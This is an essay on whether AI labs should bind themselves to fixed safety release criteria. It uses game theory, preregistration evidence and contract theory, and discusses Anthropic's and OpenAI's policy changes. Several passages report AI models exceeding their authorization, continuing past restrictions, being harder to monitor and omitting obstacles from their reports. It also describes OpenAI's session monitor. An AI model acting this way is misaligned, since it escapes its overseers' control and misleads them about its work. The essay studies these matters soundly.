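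A launch date can create the same problem as a flood plain where people build houses because they expect the government to add flood defenses once the houses are there. Suppose early safety work would get a lab's next model through its tests, at a loss to the lab of 4. The engineers may skip this work if they expect managers to release the model regardless once customers have signed contracts and the date is public. On release day, the managers then have a failing model with an expected harm of 12. They release it because the lab would lose more than 12 by delaying. If the engineers had known that a failing model would not be released, they would have done the work, and the lab would have lost 4 instead of 12.

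A competitor's launch can also lead a lab to abandon its plan to delay a failing model. For example, a lab might expect a harm of 12 from shipping the model and a loss of 10 from delaying it, so it plans to wait. If a competitor then launches, the loss from delay doubles to 20, which exceeds the harm from shipping.

| Situation | Cost of shipping | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
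| Before the rival launches | 12 | 10 | Wait |
| After the rival launches | 12 | 20 | Ship |
| After the launch, with a penalty of 9 for breaking the promise | 21 | 20 | Wait |

The penalty has to be more than 8, the difference between the lab's cost of delaying (20) and its cost of shipping (12). A penalty of 9 stops working if delay ever costs more than 21. If the penalty works, the lab never pays it, but keeping the promise still costs the lab 8 more than shipping would have.

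A lab might agree to this promise because governments and customers insist on it. The 12 covers only the harm that the lab expects to bear itself, for example through lawsuits and lost customers. If the public would bear another 30, the total expected harm from shipping is 42, which gives governments and customers good reason to insist. The lab may also gain if the promise affects what its rivals do.

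Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) studies how people bind themselves. In the story behind the title, Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens sing without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. The plan worked because other people controlled the ropes. A lab that can rewrite its own safety policy has no equivalent of the crew. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause and gave "heightened competition" as one of the reasons, according to Firstpost.

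A critic could reply that the lab in the example is right to change its mind. If the rival's model is just as dangerous, people who want to misuse such a model can already do so, and the extra harm from a second launch might be only 5. Shipping would then be better for everyone, and the lab would ship and incur the penalty of 9 for making the correct decision.

A lab can handle such cases by writing them into the rule. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that a rule can prescribe different responses to different circumstances in advance. A lab could therefore make an exception for a rival's launch, but the exception would have to be narrow. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If any competitor's launch released a lab from its promise, the promise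 would seldom last longer than that. A better exception would apply only after an outside tester had found that the rival's model gives the same dangerous help.

### What researchers learned from fixing criteria early

Scientists have a version of the same problem, because a researcher who chooses what to measure after seeing the data can usually find something that worked. Their remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish the outcome they will measure, and often how they will analyse it, before they have results.

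*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered their main outcome in advance on the public site ClinicalTrials.gov.

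In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment did significantly better on some cardiovascular measure that the researchers had not declared as the main one. If they had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, about half of the 25 trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall. They found that trials used placebos about as often in both periods, so tougher comparisons don't explain the fall. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials.

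Some journals bind researchers more firmly with a format called a registered report. As *Practical routes to preregistration* explains, reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect any data, and the journal then guarantees to publish the paper whatever the result. After that, the researchers can make only minor changes to the plan, with an editor's approval. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

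Part of that gap could arise because researchers choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt. Parapsychology is a useful comparison because most scientists think the field has nothing to find. If they are right, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance at the usual threshold. *Registered reports* gives the rate as 28.4% of 232 tests in ordinary papers, but only 8.4% of 131 tests in papers that journals had accepted in advance. The lower figure is compatible with pure chance, since its confidence interval runs from 4.0% to 16.8%.

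Looser forms of preregistration seem to have a smaller effect. *Preregistration in practice* summarizes two studies that pooled these looser forms with registered reports. Schäfer and Schwarz found positive results in 64% of preregistered papers, compared with 79% of others, and Toth and colleagues found 48% compared with 66%. These smaller gaps suggest that a commitment works better when someone else enforces it. But the studies sampled different papers, and Schäfer and Schwarz found similar effect sizes in registered reports and ordinary preregistered papers.

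Committing to a plan early doesn't appear to make research worse. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 comparable standard papers on 19 criteria. The standard papers did not score higher on any criterion, including novelty and creativity.

For AI labs, this evidence most strongly supports the claim that people report more successes when they can choose the criterion after seeing the results. It is weaker on whether a lab would obey a criterion that went against it, because a lab with a failing model loses sales, while a researcher with an accepted registered report gets a publication even if the hypothesis fails. A lab can also retrain a model until it passes, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a trial. Deaths and heart attacks remain good measures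 for decades, but FrontierMath Tier 4 was useful for little more than a year.

The most serious doubt about writing criteria early is that nobody knows what the next generation will be able to do. A lab might test carefully for the dangers of the last model and miss a new one. One answer comes from registered reports, in which researchers may add analyses after seeing the data but can't drop the ones they promised. A lab could likewise commit to releasing a model only if it passes every published test, while keeping the right to withhold a model that passes if the lab discovers an unexpected danger.

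This doesn't help if a criterion turns out to be faulty, as SWE-bench Verified did. The lab would then need someone in the journal editor's position, with no stake in whether the model passes, to approve a replacement.

### How one lab's promise affects another

Two labs each have a model that fails its safety criterion, and their losses are the same as in the earlier example. A lab that waits loses 10 if the other lab also waits and 20 if the other ships. A lab that ships loses 12 either way. Each cell gives lab A's loss first and lab B's second.

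| | Lab B waits | Lab B ships |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A waits** | 10, 10 | 20, 12 |
| **Lab A ships** | 12, 20 | 12, 12 |

Both labs are better off if both wait, and once they are waiting, neither gains by shipping. But if both are shipping, neither gains by stopping, since a lab that waits alone loses 20. Each lab's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. If lab A thinks that B will ship with probability q, A's average loss from waiting is 10 + 10q. That is less than the 12 it would lose by shipping only if q is below 20%. Lab A will therefore ship if it thinks there is even a one-in-four chance that B will, although both labs would prefer that both wait.

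Altman and Brockman complained of this kind of uncertainty when they proposed common limits on November 30. They wrote that OpenAI was increasingly making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. Their example was the company's pause in September, which they said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. In the game, a believable promise from the rival helps by lowering q, even if it doesn't change any of the costs.

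Waiting is harder to justify when there are more labs. Suppose one launch is enough to raise the loss from waiting to 20, and each of five rivals has only a 5% chance of shipping. The chance that at least one will ship is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, which is too high for the lab to wait. Amodei has drawn a similar conclusion about voluntary agreements. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he welcomed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence but argued that a single company backing out of its commitments is enough to endanger the public.

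The example so far has assumed that neither lab gains by launching first. If being alone on the market reduced the cost of shipping from 12 to 8, each lab would do better to ship regardless of what the other did. Both would then ship at a cost of 12 each, although they could both have waited at a cost of 10. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance can't solve it, because a lab that was certain its rival would wait could reduce its own cost from 10 to 8 by shipping.

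A conditional promise, "we hold if you hold", could keep both labs waiting with a fairly small penalty. A penalty of 3 for shipping while the other lab holds would raise a lab's cost from 8 to 11, above the cost of 10 for waiting. If the other lab ships first, the promise lapses and the lab can follow without penalty. An unconditional promise would need a penalty of more than 8 to keep the lab waiting after its rival had launched, and the lab would have to bear the full delay cost of 20. Labs should therefore find conditional promises easier to accept.

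If the labs could respond to each other quickly, they might not need the penalty. The first lab to ship would keep its advantage only until the other followed, and then both would be at 12, which is worse than waiting. This works only if each lab can soon tell when the other has broken its promise, and internal use of a model is much harder to detect than a launch.

A lab may accept a much longer wait if its rivals have to accept it too. Anthropic, for example, plans to try a voluntary 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on all labs.

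Labs have a good argument against promising unconditionally to hold back a release, but it doesn't apply to a promise that binds a lab only as long as the others hold back too. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes Anthropic's case for dropping its pause commitment. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the company wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In the game, the developer that pauses is the lab that loses 20 by waiting while its rival ships.

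OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that leading developers could collectively agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year, with an international organization backing the agreement.

The conditions are hard to write. In its Charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander asked who would decide whether the chance was better than even, what AGI meant, and which projects counted as safety-conscious.

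Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who posts as sjadler, found it very hard to imagine a lab yielding to a rival, partly because the lab can't easily tell how far ahead the rival is. He suggested finding ways for labs to prove a lead without revealing how they got it, and pairing this proof with "enforceable conditional commitments" to yield.

Alexander objected more broadly that promises to be careful later require nothing of a lab now. He compared OpenAI to an oil company that pledges to become environmentalist later while continuing at full speed today. He also doubted the argument that careful labs should race ahead now and use their lead to work on safety when AI becomes dangerous, which relies on the same companies turning into "model citizens when the stakes get higher" instead of using the lead to sell more products. This is also a time-inconsistency problem, because the temptation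 to sell is greatest when the lab is supposed to stop.

Rivals and the public have no reason to act on a promise if a lab loses nothing by making it. A binding promise, however, carries an expected loss from the day the lab makes it. Suppose the lab that faces a penalty of 9 sees a 25% chance that its rival will launch. If the rival does, the lab will wait and lose 20, when without the promise it could have shipped and lost 12. The promise therefore carries an expected loss of 0.25 × 8, or 2. Without the penalty, the lab would ship anyway and lose nothing by having promised, so Alexander's objection would be correct. He proposed a similar remedy himself when he asked OpenAI for firmer plans about what would trigger its commitments. He thought an oil company's legally binding promise to change at 1.5°C of warming would at least start to mean something.

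There is little direct evidence that a public commitment by one lab restrains another. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed an open letter on pacing AI development within hours of its publication, and that some people in the industry saw their later training pauses as a direct result. But both companies had also had security incidents, which were reason enough to pause. Amodei gives a more specific account based on hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Zvi likes the method but worries that recruits may cite the practice partly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about its importance. Even if Amodei is right, companies that adopt a practice to attract staff remain free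 to drop it.

### What the rule's mistakes would cost

Any fixed criterion will sometimes hold back a model that was safe. To judge whether the rule is still worthwhile, it helps to consider only the models that it stops and the lab would otherwise have shipped. Let f be the share of these models that would have caused serious harm, H the size of that harm to everyone, and D the cost of delay. The rule prevents more harm than it costs if

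f × H > D, or f > D / H

With a delay cost of 20, the results are as follows.

| Harm to everyone if an unsafe model ships (H) | Share of stopped models that must be unsafe (f) |
|---|---|
| 25 | more than 80% |
| 100 | more than 20% |
| 1,000 | more than 2% |

If the harm is 100, the rule could be wrong almost four times out of five and still be worth having, but if the harm is only 25, it has to be right most of the time. Labs should therefore bind themselves on the most serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and use their own judgement on lesser ones. The rule could also make the opposite mistake and pass an unsafe model. If passing is necessary but not sufficient for release, the lab can still stop that model, unless its staff start to treat a pass as enough.

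In medicine, an unwelcome result can be very valuable. In the Women's Health Initiative, a large trial of hormone treatment for older women, oestrogen combined with progestin increased the risk of heart disease, the trial's main outcome. Kaplan and Irvin cite an economic estimate that each dollar spent on the study returned about $140. This trial was unusually successful, and the average return is probably far lower.

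Delay may hurt a lab less than expected. When OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments in August 2026, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the next week. But The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. By these figures, total use of computing power fell by only about 2%. The restriction therefore left little hardware idle, though it did slow the company's most important product. The figures are less encouraging about safety, since a lab could comply with a hold on one model by moving the computing power to another that was nearly as dangerous.

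Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, a delay Amodei called "substantial" given how close its competitors are. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced it, according to WPXI. Investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a disaster, but Anthropic had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, and one day's price is too little evidence of how the delay will affect the company.

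The weak point of the calculation is H. A lab can estimate the revenue it would lose during a delay, but nobody has good figures for the harm from a model that hasn't been released, so an advocate of binding rules can justify almost any delay by assuming a large enough catastrophe. A delay can also do harm, for example by keeping a useful tool from people who defend computer systems. The formula can't settle how large H is, but it shows what the two sides would have to disagree about. Someone who puts the harm at 1,000 can support the rule while believing that 95% of the models it stops are safe. To reject it, an opponent would have to think either that the harm is much smaller or that the tests barely distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

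A limited penalty also limits the damage a bad rule can do. If the cost of delay rose to 30, the lab in the earlier example would pay its penalty of 9 and ship at a total cost of 21. That would be sensible if the rule was mistaken. But if the cost of delay had risen because the race had become fiercer, the lab would be paying to release a dangerous model. For harm that money can't repair, it would be safer to give an outside party the power to refuse the release.

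## Why labs keep room for judgement

### Failures that no earlier test covered

A fixed test can only catch a danger that its designers thought of. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned this from a model built to work alone on hard problems for very long periods. A limited number of staff were using the model under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but the new one often kept trying, and some of what it did went beyond its authorization. OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed this behaviour. Over a long session, a model can also take steps that each look acceptable but together lead to an outcome nobody would approve, so checking one action at a time doesn't reveal the problem.

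OpenAI paused access and wrote new evaluations based on the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. Then it replayed a small set of the earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

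If OpenAI had promised to let staff use any model that passed its existing evaluations, it would have had to break the promise or leave the model running. None of its written criteria gave it a reason to pause, so using judgement made the company safer in this case.

But OpenAI used its judgement only to restrict a model that had passed, which doesn't support letting a lab release a model that has failed. A lab can keep the first power and give up the second, as researchers do with registered reports. Some criteria will turn out to be faulty, though, and if people can add reasons for delay but never remove one, the lab will hold back more safe models. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its new safeguards conservative and has since been tuning them to interrupt users less often. A ban on waivers therefore needs some way to correct a bad criterion, preferably without relying on the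 people who want to release the model.

Labs can also cite the limits of testing as a reason to release a model and find out what it does. OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which means widening access in steps and learning from each one. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticized an earlier company post about this approach, arguing that it subtly tipped OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such evidence isn't available for failures that nobody has anticipated.

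A lab could write a criterion for unknown failures by requiring a set amount of monitored internal use before release, such as 30,000 sessions. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions would then have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, though the monitor would still have to recognize it.

### Qualities that trade off

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's Saachi Jain as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off", in this case between keeping a model within its authorized scope and avoiding laziness. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) describes laziness as taking shortcuts to an easy answer instead of doing a thorough job. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less lazy but, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls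 the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, could carry on without asking the user's permission and sometimes reached for outside tools when this could be unsafe.

Requiring a model to stay under a limit on violations and finish a minimum number of tasks prevents a useless model from passing, but it can also reject a better model than the one it accepts. Suppose a lab tests three models on 1,000 tasks each and will release only a model that finishes at least 800 tasks and exceeds its authority at most 10 times. Each model's overall score is one point per finished task, minus ten points per violation.

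| Model | Violations (limit 10) | Finished tasks (minimum 800) | Result | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 805 | Pass | 715 |
| B | 2 | 790 | Fail | 770 |
| C | 11 | 950 | Fail | 840 |

The lab can release only the model with the lowest score. Model B has fewer than a quarter of Model A's violations but completes ten tasks too few to qualify. Model C finishes far more work than either but has one violation too many.

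The more pass marks a lab sets, the more likely a good model is to fail at least one. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has separate headings for jailbreaks, hallucinations, obeying restrictions, deceiving users and monitorability, among others. If a good model has a 95% chance of passing each of twelve independent tests, it has a 54% chance of passing them all.

GPT-6.2 Astra is an example of a mixed result. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), it left more obstacles out of its reports than GPT-6 Astra did and, in early tests, was worse at resisting attempts to bypass its rules. OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals in response and said it was investigating the causes of the omissions. It also tightened the restrictions on cybersecurity, which made the model less useful than its predecessor for legitimate security work. A rule against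 any regression would have blocked the release. Without one, OpenAI could weigh the faults against the model's improvements.

OpenAI may have weighed the faults well, but outsiders can't tell whether competition affected its decision, because it hadn't published how much each fault counted. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while the two companies were competing fiercely for business customers.

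A lab can still fix a criterion in advance when there is a trade-off, by deciding beforehand how much weight to give each side. The overall score in the table would be a usable rule. Model C ranks first if each violation deducts 10 points, but with a 20-point deduction C falls to 730 and B ranks first with 750. A lab that set the deduction after seeing the results could therefore choose the winner, which is another reason to set it beforehand.

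The lab could also commit only to the limit of 10 violations. Customers notice a lazy model and can buy another one, so the lab already has a commercial reason to avoid laziness. A violation, however, may harm someone who never chose to use the model. Under this limit alone, A and B would both pass, and the lab could use its judgement to prefer B. Model C would still fail by one violation, a difference that chance could easily explain. The lab could promise in advance to run a larger second test if results are close.

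### Who decides the cases nobody listed

Economists call an agreement incomplete if it leaves out some situations that may arise. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) recalls realizing with Sanford Grossman in the 1980s that the critical question about such an agreement is who has the right to decide "the missing things". They called this the residual control right. In their theory, which Hart developed further with John Moore, the owner of an asset decides how to use it wherever the contract leaves its use open.

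Hart's example is a power plant built next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but the two companies can't list every possible impurity in their contract. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. The mining company may be within its rights to deliver high-ash coal, and it can charge the power company a high price for anything better. The power company could have avoided this by buying the mine at the start, which would have given it the right to choose the coal. But the mine's manager would then have less reason to look for better ways of running it, because the new owner could take part of the gain.

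A lab owns its models, so it decides anything its promises don't cover. If it has promised safeguards against biological weapons and cyberattacks, and its next model is dangerous in some other way, the lab alone decides what to do. This is reasonable in most cases, because the lab knows the model best and would have less reason to improve its products if outsiders could veto every detail.

Hart's work on prisons with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny suggests a limit to this reasoning. American governments' contracts with private prison companies cover food, hygiene and health care in some detail, but are much less complete on guard quality and the use of force, so a company can hire cheap, unqualified guards without breaking its contract. The three economists concluded that the case for private operation is weak in maximum security prisons, where preventing violence is paramount. Private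 operation may make sense in halfway houses, where violence is a relatively small problem and new ideas matter more. By the same logic, when a lab's release criteria don't cover a case, the lab should decide if the
 case mostly affects its own customers, and someone who represents the public should decide if it could cause grave harm to others.

An agreement can also transfer control when something measurable happens. Hart describes a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of contracts between start-ups and venture capitalists. The investors may gain control of the board if, for example, earnings fall below a level set in advance, even if the founder hasn't broken any promise.

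A lab could adopt the same arrangement for dangerous capabilities. If a model reached the Critical level, an outside body would decide whether to release it. The lab would have to define only the level of danger in advance, which OpenAI has already done. The outside body could then judge whether the safeguards were good enough, the part OpenAI has found hardest to specify before it has a model.

Judgement has a further cost that Hart and Moore examined in 2008. In a version of their model, a buyer values a product at 20, and the seller's cost is usually 10 but sometimes 16. A rigid contract fixes the price at 10, so there is no sale when the cost is 16. A flexible contract lets the buyer choose a price between 10 and 16 once both sides know the cost. When the cost is 10, the buyer pays 10. The seller had hoped for 16, feels cheated of 6, and retaliates with poorer work that costs the buyer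 a fraction θ of this grievance. If π is the probability of the high cost, the buyer does better with the rigid contract when

10(1 − π) > (10 − 6θ)(1 − π) + 4π

If θ is one half, this holds whenever π is below about 43%. The buyer should therefore give up some profitable sales to avoid the resentment that discretion causes. Hart, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder tested the idea with students in a laboratory. Buyers chose rigid contracts a significant fraction of the time and earned more from them than from flexible ones. Sellers seldom retaliated when the price was fixed.

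The parallel with AI labs is loose because no price is involved, but other labs and the public may react to discretion in a similar way. If they can't tell a justified exception from an excuse, they may stop cooperating even with a lab that uses its judgement honestly. Flexibility is worth this risk only if exceptional cases are fairly common.

Legal scholars have long debated a related choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, defines the difference by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court gives a standard its content afterwards. A rule can still be complicated and include many exceptions. Rules typically take more work to write, but standards take more work for people to interpret and for courts to apply. People are also more likely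 to follow a rule if they can easily work out its meaning in advance.

A rule is worth writing for decisions that come up often. If a rule takes 100 more hours to write than a standard and saves 10 hours each time someone applies it, it makes up for the extra work after ten decisions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks apart, so its decisions about familiar dangers recur quickly. A rule makes sense for these decisions if its tests don't become obsolete before it has been used enough to justify the extra work. For a danger that nobody has seen before, a standard takes less work and is probably better.

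But the legal case for standards doesn't support letting labs judge themselves. A driver doesn't decide whether his own driving was reasonable. OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risk is a standard, but OpenAI's own management applies it. On November 30, OpenAI proposed shared standards that it wants labs to apply consistently. That seems difficult if each lab interprets the standards for itself.

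### When a fixed rule does harm

Holding back a new model leaves people using the old one, which may be worse. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But Astra was harder to monitor, so a rule against any loss of monitorability would have blocked its release and left customers with Sol.

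A lower failure rate doesn't guarantee less harm. Suppose the old model has 10 serious failures per million tasks and handles 100 million tasks a month, which makes 1,000 failures a month. The new model has 4 per million. If it replaces the old model and handles the same number of tasks, failures fall to 400. If people give it three times as many tasks because it is more useful, failures rise to 1,200. Use may well grow, since newer models are often cheaper as well as better; Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra costs developers 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. A more capable model can also do more damage each time it fails.

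The comparison between Sol and Astra also has weaknesses. Sol's production safeguards protected its customers, so they presumably faced a rate below 48%. Astra's clean result is somewhat less reassuring because Astra is harder to monitor.

The argument for a safer successor therefore holds when the lab withdraws the older model, compares the two with the safeguards customers will get, and finds the new one no worse on the most serious dangers. Without these conditions, the argument would justify almost any release, because nearly every new model is better than the last at something. A lab's rule could make an exception for a model that misses a criterion but does better on it than the model it replaces, provided the lab withdraws the older model within 30 days. Astra wouldn't have qualified under a monitorability criterion. If the old model were so dangerous that blocking its successor seemed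 perverse, the lab could restrict the old model without waiting for a new one.

Some opponents of limits argue that a fixed rule lets a less careful rival take the lead. CBS News reports the argument at the national level, where restrictions on AI research could let China outpace the United States. A lab can similarly argue that if it holds back, customers will move to a competitor with weaker safeguards, leaving the careful lab with less money for research and less influence over what others do.

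A rival's planned release can justify breaking a criterion only if the rival is close to launching, and there should be evidence from outside the lab that the rival's model is less safe. The lab's own release must also take users away from the rival. That is plausible for everyday harms such as bad medical advice, because a customer who asks one model may not ask the other. It is much less plausible for help with weapons, because an attacker needs only one model that provides it, and releasing a second model gives him another chance to get that help without making the first any safer.

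Every lab can make this argument about every other lab, and if they all do, nobody's criteria have any effect. The argument is especially easy to abuse when it refers to a rival's secret model that outsiders can't test. A lab that makes it in good faith should be able to state beforehand what evidence would defeat it, such as a rival's postponed launch or a good result from an independent tester. If no such evidence would change the lab's decision, the lab has some other reason for it.

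### Designs between a fixed rule and free judgement

A lab can set a few minimum criteria that every model must meet, and use its judgement on any model that meets them. This would have let OpenAI restrict its long-running model in 2026 even though the existing tests had shown no problems. The main risk is that the lab sets the criteria too low. Outsiders can check for this by applying the criteria to past models. If they would have stopped none of those models, including any the lab withheld or had to roll back, they probably add little.

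A published override lets the lab release a model that fails a test, but only after publishing the failing result, its reasons for going ahead and the name of the person who decided. This is useful when the test is flawed, as with SWE-bench Verified. But overrides can become routine if embarrassment is the only deterrent. The lab could further discourage them by requiring an outside tester's consent, or by limiting the model to vetted customers until it passes a corrected test.

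A rule that expires makes the lab review its tests before they become useless. FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted 14 months, so it would be sensible for a rule based on a benchmark to expire after one year. The lab also has to decide what happens if it doesn't renew the rule in time. If the rule lapses in October, the lab can avoid it by launching in November. If the lab can't release anything until it has adopted a replacement, it has a strong reason to renew on time, though it might still choose an easier test.

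Finally, a lab could amend a rule at any time but apply each amendment only from the next model on. This removes much of the temptation to weaken a criterion, because the lab doesn't yet know how the next model will score. It works only if the lab can't count an updated version of the current model as the next one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends had reported that OpenAI would keep refining the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra. If a rule had treated each decimal release as a new model, OpenAI could have relaxed a criterion during those weeks with a fair idea of how its next release would score. Applying amendments only from the next pretraining run would prevent this, but one pretrained model can support a long series of products, and a faulty criterion would then apply to all of them.

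The grades below assume that a lab adopts each design on its own, without an outside party to enforce it.

| Design | Stated before the result | Specific enough to fail | Costly to drop | Checkable by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor with judgement above it | Yes for the floor, no for the rest | Yes for the floor | No stated penalty | The floor, if the lab publishes the scores |
| Rule with a published override | Yes, including the procedure for an override | Yes: releasing a failed model without the notice is a breach | Embarrassment only | Yes, if the lab must publish failing scores |
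| Rule that expires | Yes, until the expiry date | Yes, while it lasts | No stated penalty, and free to drop at expiry if it simply lapses | The dates, and the results if published |
| Amendments only for the next model | Yes, most reliably of the four | Yes, if the lab defines "next model" | No stated penalty, and free to change for later models | In part: outsiders may not know when training began |

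All four can have the first two properties, at least in part, but none makes the promise hard to drop. A lab that controls the whole arrangement can abandon the floor, the notice and the amendment rule together.

The designs can be combined. A lab might set minimum criteria for the gravest dangers and apply amendments only to models it hasn't begun to pretrain. Only an outside tester with no stake in the launch could waive a criterion that proved faulty. The lab could still hold back a model for an unforeseen reason or choose between two models that both passed. To release a model that had failed, it would have to persuade the tester that the test was wrong.

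## What labs did when their stated criteria became costly

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Some criteria in these frameworks later conflicted with what a lab wanted to do. In the cases that became public, labs rewrote the criterion, argued about what it meant, or accepted a delay.

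### Anthropic's first year with fixed tests

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy named some of its tests in advance and set a timetable for them. After a year the company checked its own compliance, and the policy's version history page still lists the shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026).

| What Anthropic did in the first year | What it changed in October 2024 |
|---|---|
| Finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | Extended the interval to six months |
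| Replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy with ones it thought stronger | Clarified the wording on whether this required a change of policy |
| Left basic techniques out of some tests, such as letting the model reason step by step | Began to keep track of such gaps |
| Ran tests in one domain that couldn't establish the required sixfold safety margin | Noted in the new policy that its methods couldn't predict this margin confidently |

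Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than a minimal risk, and a three-day delay is minor. But in the same revision it stopped specifying its tests in advance. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that predefined tests may miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger requires, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. From then on, staff had to make a case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold.

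This is good practical evidence against fixing a particular test long in advance, because Anthropic tried it and stopped after 13 months. But the replacement gave the company more discretion, since Anthropic both made the case and decided whether it was good enough.

Two months afterwards, Holden Karnofsky, who later led Anthropic's work on version 3.0, defended frequent revision in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He compared early safety commitments to a rough first version of a product, which a company releases to find its faults. He suggested that critics look less at a framework's rigour and more at how often the company revises it and whether it settles the questions it left open.

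Anthropic does well on frequency of revision, having issued eight versions of its policy by May 2026, four of them within 13 weeks. But a revision can improve or weaken a policy, and readers have to compare the texts to find out which happened. In May 2026, the month before it launched Claude Fable 5, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". That summary could describe either a looser or a stricter threshold. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy with most new versions, so anyone can check what changed.

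### A footnote changed eight days before a launch

Under the 2025 policy, a model that could give serious help with chemical or biological weapons needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These included the ASL-3 Security Standard, which was meant to stop people from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the lab's safeguards.

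On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote about which thieves the standard had to stop. The old text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees whom a government has recruited or coerced. The new text excluded all state-compromised insiders and sophisticated insiders in general. This added, for example, a skilled engineer who planned to sell the weights on his own account to the explicit exclusions.

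Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had put ASL-3 protections in place. The company described the amendment as minor. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, objected that Anthropic had quietly lowered its requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them.

How serious this was depends on whether Anthropic's security would have met the old standard. If it would have, Anthropic gained nothing from the amendment and could have made it after the launch. If not, Anthropic would have had to delay Opus 4 or breach its policy under the old footnote. There is a reasonable case for the new text, because stopping a determined expert who already works with the weights is very hard. Anthropic could have made that case months earlier, or applied the change starting with the next model.

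The policy allowed Anthropic to make this amendment, but the amendment removed the benefit of having stated the criterion in advance, at least where this kind of thief is concerned.

### Exceptions for a careless rival

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework before it needed to use one. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

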